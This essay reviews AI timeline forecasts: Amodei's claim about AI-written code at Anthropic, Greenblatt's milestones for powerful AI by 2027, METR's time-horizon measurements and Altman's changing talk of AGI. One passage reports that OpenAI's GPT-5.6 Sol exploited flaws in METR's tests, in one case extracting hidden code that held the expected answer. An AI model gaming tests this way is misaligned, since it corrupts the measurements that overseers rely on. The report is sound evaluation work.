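Greenblatt also tried to work out how wrong Amodei had been. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half, so he read Amodei as giving the prediction roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six months. On a reasonable reading of the prediction, Greenblatt now expected it to take 9 to 15 months, or until between December 2025 and June 2026. He reckoned that his own forecast, had he written one down, would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given the actual outcome about twice the probability.

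That counts only modestly against Amodei, since about a third of the events a good forecaster gives a 65% chance don't happen. Greenblatt was more bothered that Amodei had said the prediction came true. He worried that Anthropic would be just as slow to admit it if its prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 proved wrong.

The prediction also looks better when compared with where Anthropic started. Before the company released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its merged code. If Greenblatt's 50% is about right, the share rose at least tenfold in eight months. Those months included August, when commentators were asking whether AI had stopped improving.

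### Anthropic's later figures

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote that Claude had produced all of his code for more than two months, and "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported this and made the same claim about OpenAI in its headline. Anthropic's own measurement was lower, with more than 80% of merged lines attributed to Claude in May, two months after Amodei's deadline for AI to write "essentially all" code.

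Anthropic called this a conservative figure. Its tracking missed some of Claude's work, and other software automatically generated some of the remaining code. People therefore wrote less than 20% of the code, perhaps much less. Even so, "more than 80%" is weak support for "essentially all". Amodei said only that AI "may" reach that level, so his prediction would not be wrong if it didn't.

The highest official figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October as a step towards selling shares to the public. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Investors can sue over false statements in the filing, so it deserves more trust than a remark on stage. Greenblatt had asked for an official figure with a precise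 account of what it measured, but Anthropic gave only the figure. As Montoro pointed out, the company did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

### How late the prediction was

The table measures each reading against 10 September 2025, the end of the six months.

| Reading | Evidence | How late |
|---|---|---|
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Redwood Research: closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 | On time, or late by a few months |
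| Merged code at Anthropic | Redwood Research: about 50% in October 2025; Anthropic: over 80% in May 2026 | Probably eight months or more |
| "Code contributions" at Anthropic | Montoro: over 90% in September 2026 | About a year at most |
| All professional code | No reliable count | Almost 15 months so far, if it has not yet happened |

If the prediction was about Anthropic, "code" most naturally means merged code. On that reading the date moved, probably by eight months to a year. Amodei defended the original date only by counting code that engineers throw away or by pointing to the teams that used Claude most, and both defenses redefine the prediction.

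Figures from outside Anthropic are scarce. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said AI had written 95% or more of the code at about a quarter of the companies in its winter 2025 group. New companies have no old code to maintain and prioritize speed, so they should be among the first to reach such levels, yet about three quarters of these had not. A little over six months after the prediction, The Information published an assessment generated by Claude, which gave the prediction an F and estimated that AI wrote 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of code in production. A language model cannot count the world's code, so these numbers are little better than guesses. But none of the evidence suggests that the industry as a whole was anywhere near 90% in September 2025.

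### Why share of code says little about usefulness

When Amodei defended the prediction in October 2025, he added that teams were now roughly ten times as productive. A tenfold gain would follow from the 90% figure only if engineers did nothing but write code and spent no time on the AI's share. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and half on meetings, design and reviewing colleagues' work. If AI eliminates 90% of the coding time, 55% of the original week remains, so the engineer works about 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt guessed that the real gain when AI writes 90% of code would be less than twofold.

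One reader of Greenblatt's post argued that a gain below fourfold would be surprising if AI wrote 90% of merged code and engineers still checked its quality. But checking takes time, and Anthropic has since found that review has become a bottleneck because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

AI also makes code so much easier to produce that people ask for much more of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If that engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand, the 2026 figure would be 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, the other 160 would still exceed the original 100, so Claude's share could have reached 80% without replacing any of the code people used to write. In practice it did replace many handwritten lines, since some of those 160 are automatically generated,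 but much of the rise in its share came from extra code.

Some of the extra code is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Without Claude nobody would have made them, so they did not save Anthropic four years of work.

Line counts are also a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in the code merged by a typical engineer, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". By the third quarter, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that output rose more than fivefold from one quarter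 to the next. The earlier figure describes merged code and a typical engineer, while the later one is an average of code "contributed", which a few people running many copies of Claude could raise substantially.

Counting lines also does not measure the quality of the code. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, so a line of AI-written code was worth more in May 2026 than when Amodei declared his prediction true.

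Writing code is also a smaller part of AI research than one might infer from the 90% figure. *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (iProfesional, 2026) reports that Claude took part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 but led only 26%. In January 2026, Amodei made a more demanding prediction, that AI might be handling most of software engineers' work in six to twelve months. That window runs from July 2026 to January 2027 and has not quite closed.

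### What staff said about their own speed

Estimates by Anthropic's staff of their own productivity gains come closer to measuring usefulness, and in 2025 they were far below tenfold. In an August survey, 132 engineers and researchers reported a gain of about 50%, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September, reports the views of seven researchers who tried an early version of that model on their own work. One thought it had roughly doubled their overall productivity, but most of the other estimates were gains of between 20% and 40%. None of the seven thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher.

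By March 2026, reported productivity gains were much higher. Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much as without any AI, a gain of 300%.

These surveys show another weakness in using the share of code to measure AI's usefulness. Claude's share of merged code rose from about 50% in October 2025 to over 80% the following May. Over roughly the same period, the gain that staff reported grew about tenfold, from around 30% to 300%. Like the share of research that Claude leads, its share of code has to level off as it nears 100%, even if AI's usefulness is growing faster than before.

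Self-reports can be badly wrong, however. In METR's trial, AI tools slowed down programmers who believed they were working faster. To estimate a speed-up, people have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI, and someone who has not written code by hand for months has little to compare with. People may also count work they would otherwise have skipped. Such work made up 27% of what staff did with Claude's help in the August 2025 survey.

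Anthropic tried to avoid that last problem in the March poll by asking only about the kinds of project people would have worked on anyway. It still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than fourfold, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the question. Any overestimate matters to forecasters such as the AI Futures Project, who use staff surveys to estimate how much AI is speeding up AI development. But the error would have to be very large to erase the change since 2025. Even if staff were only twice as fast in March 2026, half of what they reported, that would be a much bigger gain than most of the Sonnet 4.5 testers had claimed six months earlier.

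## A test of Anthropic's date: Ryan Greenblatt's milestones and what 2026 showed

Anthropic gave a date for powerful AI but did not say what AI should be able to do six months or a year before it. In late 2025 Greenblatt tried to work out those intermediate capabilities, so that people could start checking the forecast in spring 2026 instead of waiting until 2027. He had recently become more doubtful about very early dates, partly because of GPT-5.

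### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought AI might improve unusually fast that year because companies were putting far more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. He thought METR's 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell less, from 50% to 45%.

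Greenblatt did not think progress had stalled. By his calculation, the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, though a single jump with OpenAI's o3 could explain the difference. A year of growth at or above the trend made him more confident that AI had not levelled off after GPT-4. One reader objected that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, in which case its performance would be little evidence of AI's limits. But Greenblatt based his judgment on the whole year, including several other large training runs that had produced no great leap.

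Greenblatt expected the length of tasks AI can complete to double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, AI would have a 50% chance of completing two-week tasks around the start of 2028, and an 80% chance of completing month-long tasks in about four years. Reaching the month-long milestone by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he thought was about 25% likely. Even then, he expected automating research engineering to take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research to take perhaps 3 to 18 months more.

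### What powerful AI would have to do

Amodei defined powerful AI by its abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research translated those abilities into work that AI could take over. Greenblatt argued that an AI as capable, fast and numerous as Amodei described should be able to advance AI research with essentially no human help, at least about as fast as people would. In most scientific fields, it should be able to take over nearly all the remote research at any one company or laboratory. It should also be able to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people do from a computer. He guessed that there would be enough copies to do more than a quarter of such work in the United States, if companies used them for that and the law allowed it.

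Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously could not do any of it by the start of July 2027. He thought AI research would be the easiest part to judge, because AI companies want to automate it as soon as they can and their staff will know whether they have. A company might keep its best model secret, but he expected strong public evidence to follow fairly soon.

### Working backwards from March 2027

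Greenblatt based his schedule on *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI speeds up its own development. He placed powerful AI in September 2027, halfway between two of the scenario's stages. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. The other is an AI that is superhuman at remote work in general.

He also judged that real AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had put it in June 2025, so the scenario had 27 months left. Anthropic's date, which he took to be March 2027, was only 17 months away, so everything had to happen in roughly 60% of the scenario's time. For example, the scenario's superhuman coder arrives six months before powerful AI, and in the compressed version this gap shrinks to about three and a half months. He filled in the other milestones partly by judgement, assuming that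 progress would speed up.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5x | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | Not listed | All or nearly all research engineering |
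| February 2027 | Not listed | All or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not listed | Powerful AI |

A 3x speed-up means AI is worth as much to the company as having its research engineers do their whole job, including meetings, three times as fast. The tasks are a random sample of engineering work inside an AI company, and their length is the time they take a human, as in METR's tests.

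Greenblatt set these milestones himself, and Anthropic could miss one and still be right about 2027 if a breakthrough came late. But he assumed Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress. If anything, his schedule is generous, because anyone who gives powerful AI more than a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027 should also think it might well arrive months sooner, which would require even faster progress in 2026.

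### Why Greenblatt gave the date 6%

Greenblatt expected AI in December 2026 to be roughly where the table puts it in March 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically managing tasks nearly a day long. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and thought getting there that soon would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough.

Greenblatt relied mainly on METR's trend. He extended it to the end of 2026 and got a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours. He guessed that horizons on real work inside an AI company were half as long as on METR's tidier tasks, or about an hour and a half in October 2025. Reaching two-week tasks (80 working hours) from there by June 2026 would take 5.7 doublings in eight months, or one every six weeks, compared with a long-run rate of one every seven months.

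The trend would be a poor guide if AI sped up its own development well before it could do all the engineering. Greenblatt replied that engineers can become much faster without AI progress speeding up nearly as much. He estimated that making them ten times as fast might make AI progress only around 70% faster. The trend might also steepen without automation, since an AI that can notice and correct its own mistakes can keep going on longer and longer tasks. He expected this to matter eventually, but for the schedule to hold, it would have to take almost full effect within the next two doublings. He thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happened about once a decade, at least in automating software engineering.

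Greenblatt had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether. They could argue that AI could hardly do software projects by itself eighteen months earlier and was now fairly good at them, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate software engineering. He conceded that the METR trend had been making predictions for only a short time, and that researchers might have picked it out because it looked neat. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers at AI companies more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

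But even if AI fully automated engineering by then, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them, and the last few skills needed to replace engineers could be unusually hard to train. Powerful AI might follow one to four years after that.

Greenblatt also wrote that he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15% if engineers were about three times as fast in June 2026 and AI usually succeeded at multi-week tasks. If 2026 went as he expected, he thought Anthropic should admit its mistake.

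### METR's measurements in 2026

METR's time horizon estimates reached 16 hours in March, nine months earlier than the trend implied. It had already estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That month METR also tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

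Greenblatt had proposed checking his schedule by halving METR's horizons. Half of METR's 16-hour estimate is eight hours, or one working day, which was the March 2026 milestone. By that measure, AI was keeping pace with Anthropic's forecast that spring and had already reached the level he expected in December. The uncertainty is large, since halving METR's range gives about four to 28 hours.

The same method cannot test the June milestone. Two-week tasks inside a company would correspond to a METR horizon of 160 hours, ten times the limit above which METR considers its estimates unreliable. Cheating also made horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

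The LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Converting METR's horizons to real work adds much more uncertainty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data on work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Greenblatt had assumed a factor of two for the 50% horizon.

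Part of this gap may come from the 80% threshold. If a fifth of the tasks in a sample are impossible as stated, even a perfect AI can only just reach 80%, and a slightly imperfect one will have a very short horizon. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this problem, but OpenAI's was still short. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Greenblatt's September milestone required success on most engineering tasks that take many months. OpenAI was very far from meeting it, unless its research tasks are much harder than typical engineering. Anthropic, which made the forecast, had not released comparable data, as Naam complained.

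### Greenblatt's update in 2026

Greenblatt changed his mind mostly in February, after Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's coding models had beaten his expectations. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), where SWE means software engineering, he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at perhaps 26%, close to the 25% he had given before GPT-5 disappointed him. He had also expected AI to improve a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to improve considerably faster.

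Greenblatt wrote that he had been wrong about large programming tasks that need few new ideas and that AI can check easily, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. The AI can write a set of tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat, so it can usually recover from an early mistake. He had expected 50% horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thought they were around 20 times as long, somewhere between a month and several years. The trend for this kind of work had already steepened, sooner than he had expected.

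Greenblatt tried this himself on two software projects that he thought could each take people 3 to 30 years of work. With an hour or two of written guidance and occasional reminders, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. It did much worse on a research problem that people had already worked hard to optimize. There it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because it was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

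These results explain why his forecast did not move further. Most research at AI companies requires either expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try and how to interpret the results, and he thought AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to act on its own. He estimated that, at the current pace, AI was at least several years from using expensive resources as well as the best human researchers. He expected AI research to reach "parity" in early 2031, meaning that a company would then do better to lose all its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Cotra's median for a similar milestone was about a year earlier.

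Greenblatt's update raised his estimate of the chance of early powerful AI, but Anthropic's date still looked unlikely. His 26% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 implies a considerably lower chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

### Faster engineers and faster progress

Estimates of how much AI sped up engineers in early 2026 varied widely. Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold gain in March, well above the 1.8x milestone. A METR study published in February had found gains of only 1.04x to 1.2x. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's own estimate for coding at AI companies was then 2x. The post also reported Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all the human work that goes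 into AI research. If these estimates are about right, engineers had already reached the speed Greenblatt expected for December, but had missed the June milestone of almost 3x.

Newer models helped more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used only one task, chosen for a trial of the method, but the gain comes on top of whatever help Opus 4.6 already gave.

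The best evidence for Anthropic's schedule is the pace of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that this pace had roughly doubled, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

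In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimate implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario reaches that level in April 2027, and Greenblatt's compressed version reaches it around the end of November 2026. By this measure, Anthropic was almost exactly on schedule for powerful AI in March 2027.

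Greenblatt had thought that making engineers ten times as fast might produce the same 1.7-fold acceleration, but even Anthropic's staff had claimed a much smaller engineering speedup in March. Perhaps AI was helping with parts of research other than engineering, or had improved very quickly since the spring. METR may also have overestimated the acceleration, since it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3x.

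### Amodei's definition in December 2026

AI clearly meets the part of Amodei's definition about proving unsolved theorems. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December LessWrong analysis, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

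AI also largely meets the requirement to write difficult software from scratch, at least where the result is easy to test. Greenblatt's trials in the spring showed this with weaker models, although the quality of their code fell short.

Biology and writing are harder cases, because a computer can check a proof or run a program but cannot easily grade a research plan or a novel. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which added more open-ended work to its tests. METR asked AI models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research,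 so the models' failure to design useful ones is direct evidence against the claim that AI could soon do all of that research alone.

Current models can use a screen, mouse and keyboard, as Amodei required, but not more skillfully than the most capable people. In January METR (2026) noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. They have improved since then, but not enough to meet Amodei's standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long.

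The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether AI can work independently like a smart employee. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professionals'. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

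This sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence against a plateau. But the best model still fell short of the professional on almost three in five projects, and powerful AI would have to outdo the best people in the world. Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

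Amodei also specified millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, which means many agents are probably slower than he specified. Outsiders can't easily check the number of copies, because it depends on how much computing power a company could switch from training to running them.

AI also cannot yet run AI research without people, which is the easiest of Greenblatt's tests to judge. Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. Unreleased models may be stronger than the public ones, but a company with powerful AI would have little reason to keep people leading most of its research.

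As of early December 2026, AI meets the definition in mathematics, comes close in programming and falls short on independent work across most fields. The forecast has not failed yet, because Greenblatt's cut-off is July 2027. For Anthropic to be right, AI would have to take over essentially all of AI research within seven months, including choosing what to study, which was still one of its weakest skills in November.

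## OpenAI: from knowing how to build AGI to dated research goals

Amodei changed his dates for powerful AI but kept his definition of it. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave few dates for AGI and grew less interested in what the term meant. In October 2025 OpenAI set itself two narrower goals with deadlines, and in September 2026 it announced that it had met the first.

### What Altman predicted in January 2025

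In his blog post *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date for AGI, and a company can know how to build something years before it has built it, but the post is often quoted as a forecast. His only date was for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" during 2025 and make a material difference to what companies produce. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* merged the two statements and reported that he had predicted AGI in 2025.

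Altman did give a date for AGI in a Bloomberg interview published at about the same time. Time quotes his forecast that AGI "will probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Anthropic named the same limit two months later. Altman also admitted in the interview that he had once given a "totally random" date for AGI, 2025, which was simply ten years after OpenAI's founding. A columnist for NDTV found his candor refreshing until he "breezily" made the new prediction.

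The larger problem with the new prediction was the term AGI, which Altman called "very sloppy" in the same interview. He preferred OpenAI's five levels, which run from chatbots to systems that can do the work of a whole organization. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said that some people would call each level AGI. If so, his forecast for January 2029 had already come true by some definitions and might be decades off by others.

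Two weeks after his blog post *Reflections*, Altman tried to stop a rumor among some fans that OpenAI already had AGI. OpenAI employees had helped to start it by posting teasers about new models. Fortune (2025) reported on 20 January that Altman had told fans to cut their expectations "100x". This was consistent with *Reflections*, since he had never said that OpenAI had built AGI.

### From "sloppy" to "whooshed by"

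In June 2025 Altman told a conference held by the data company Snowflake that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter". He said that people define the term differently, and that the same person often defines it in different ways. AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025) reports that he argued debates over the definition distract from how quickly AI is improving.

That month Altman also published a much bolder essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He again gave no date for AGI, but he wrote that agents that could do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that could "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

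The 2026 prediction has held. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, but many new results remained. The robot prediction is not yet due.

Altman's best-known remark about AGI is that it is "not a super useful term", which he said on CNBC in August when asked about GPT-5 and AGI. After GPT-5's launch, he told Wired that critics had misunderstood the model, and the magazine presented his attitude to AGI as having changed.

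Altman was still giving dates, though. In September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030. Fortune (2025) called this his boldest prediction yet about when AI would surpass human intelligence. His wording seems to imply a probability of 90% or more, but the milestone is extremely vague. Computers have for decades done things that people cannot, and Altman did not say which things he meant.

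OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, says the Turing test as popularly understood, in which a computer passes for a person in conversation, "went whooshing by" without much effect on daily life. In December Altman suggested that AGI might also have "whooshed by" already, Windows Central reported.

Altman's suggestion that AGI might have arrived is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own work-based definition, since the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had succeeded on just 2.5% of projects two months earlier. He could make it only by using a lower standard for AGI. He had made a similar point at the Technical University of Munich, where, according to The Decoder, he said that ten years earlier "a lot of people" would have taken a system like GPT-4 for AGI. The lower standard also changes the meaning of his forecast of AGI by January 2029. If AGI had already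 arrived in 2025, the forecast came true three years early, but for an achievement that few of his listeners would have had in mind.

By July 2026 he was saying that, for the first time in more than a decade, he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligent AI (Fortune, 2026).

### Did GPT-5 put him off the term?

Altman began playing down AGI before GPT-5 launched, which contradicts the usual account that he stopped talking about it after the model disappointed people. VentureBeat noted his softer tone on AGI as early as January 2024. He called the term sloppy seven months before the launch and dismissed the question of its meaning two months before.

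He had also begun to lower expectations of what AGI would do. At a New York Times event in December 2024, he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". He said the world would go on in mostly the same way, and a long stretch of progress would then lead from AGI to superintelligence. *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, a report from The Verge, contrasts this with OpenAI's claim almost two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity".

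Even the CNBC remark came too early to be a response to GPT-5's reception. Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super useful term'* (2025) is dated Monday 11 August and places the interview in the previous week. GPT-5 came out on Thursday 7 August, so Altman spoke no later than the day after the launch, when the complaints had barely begun. He would have known how good the model was long before then, though, so he may have been privately disappointed.

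GPT-5 may have sped up Altman's move away from the term "AGI", but that move had already begun. In January he had complained about the term while still using it in a forecast. On the eve of the launch, he was still calling GPT-5 a "significant step" towards AGI. He seems to have found the term useful when promoting a model and less useful when an interviewer asked whether the model qualified. By the autumn his forecasts were about "extraordinarily capable models" instead.

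### Did agents join the workforce in 2025?

Altman said that agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. Strictly speaking, a prediction worded this way could not fail, but many people took it as a forecast, so whether it came true still matters.

In software, agents did join the workforce. By October, Claude was probably writing about half of Anthropic's merged code. But Anthropic adopted agents unusually early. Even at OpenAI, the median researcher used coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer combined hours than its people worked.

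If agents had barely changed the median researcher's work at the company that made them, they probably had not materially changed the output of companies in general. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates the turning point to the very end of the year. In January 2026 he wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable.

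The first part of the prediction therefore held for programming. The second part moved to 2026, when spending on agents at OpenAI rose quickly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and by October $2,400 worth.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

AGI also had a contractual meaning in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in the company by January 2025 and was its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies had not published the terms, but according to Time's summary of what reporters had learned, AGI would count as achieved when a system was capable of generating the maximum total profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, then $100 billion. OpenAI's board had "reasonable discretion" to decide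 when a system met that threshold.

This definition has little to do with intelligence. A system that could do every job in an office would fail the test if competition kept its price low, while a much narrower system might pass if it was profitable enough. The definition also fits badly with Altman's forecast of AGI by January 2029. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and did not expect its first profit until 2029, when it thought annual revenue might reach $100 billion. Profits of $100 billion could hardly come until some years later. To declare AGI by Altman's date, the board would have had to decide that a system was capable of earning the money well before it had done so, and Microsoft would have had strong reason to object.

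OpenAI and Microsoft changed the clause on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI. A verified declaration would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft.

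The old clause gave Altman a reason to be careful about saying that OpenAI had built AGI, since his largest backer could have taken it as the first step in a legal dispute. By December 2025 he could suggest, with no contractual consequences, that AGI had already passed. The timing suggests that the clause influenced what he said, but it can't explain everything. It did not stop him from predicting AGI by January 2029, and OpenAI had some reason to keep using the term because it stood to gain from declaring AGI.

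### Tegmark's charge

Max Tegmark suspected that companies were dodging regulation, which suggests a different motive for the vagueness. A government would struggle to write rules for AGI if the companies building it say nobody knows what it is.

Altman's remarks in December 2024 give this some support. He said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment". He may have believed this, but it was also convenient for him, because lawmakers have less reason to act before AGI arrives if it will change little and the dangers come later.

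On the other hand, Altman wrote in June 2025 that the takeoff had started and superintelligence was close, which someone trying to keep regulators calm is unlikely to write. Superintelligence is a more alarming idea than AGI, and in January he had said on X that he thought the public should be asked whether it wanted superintelligence. His complaint about the term AGI was also fair, since OpenAI alone had a definition based on work, a five-level scale and a secret definition based on profit.

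OpenAI's conduct in 2026 also counts against Tegmark's reading. In September the company wrote that it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules. A duty to publish measurements is a light form of regulation, and OpenAI made its request soon after a serious security incident, when it needed to rebuild trust. Even so, it was asking for rules about what it was trying to build. Vagueness about AGI probably made OpenAI harder to regulate in 2025, but there is little evidence that this was why Altman was vague.

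### The goals of October 2025

Altman and Pachocki announced new research goals in a livestream on the day OpenAI changed its structure. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* reported that the company was aiming for an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The second deadline was March 2028. Harvey (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the AI researcher would be able to handle entire research projects autonomously.

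These goals were weaker than forecasts, because a company may aim for something it doesn't expect to achieve. Altman wrote at the time that OpenAI might "totally fail". Pachocki was also cautious about the longer term, saying only that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. In 2026, around the release of GPT-5.5, he described AI progress as surprisingly slow but promised big leaps ahead, The Decoder reported.

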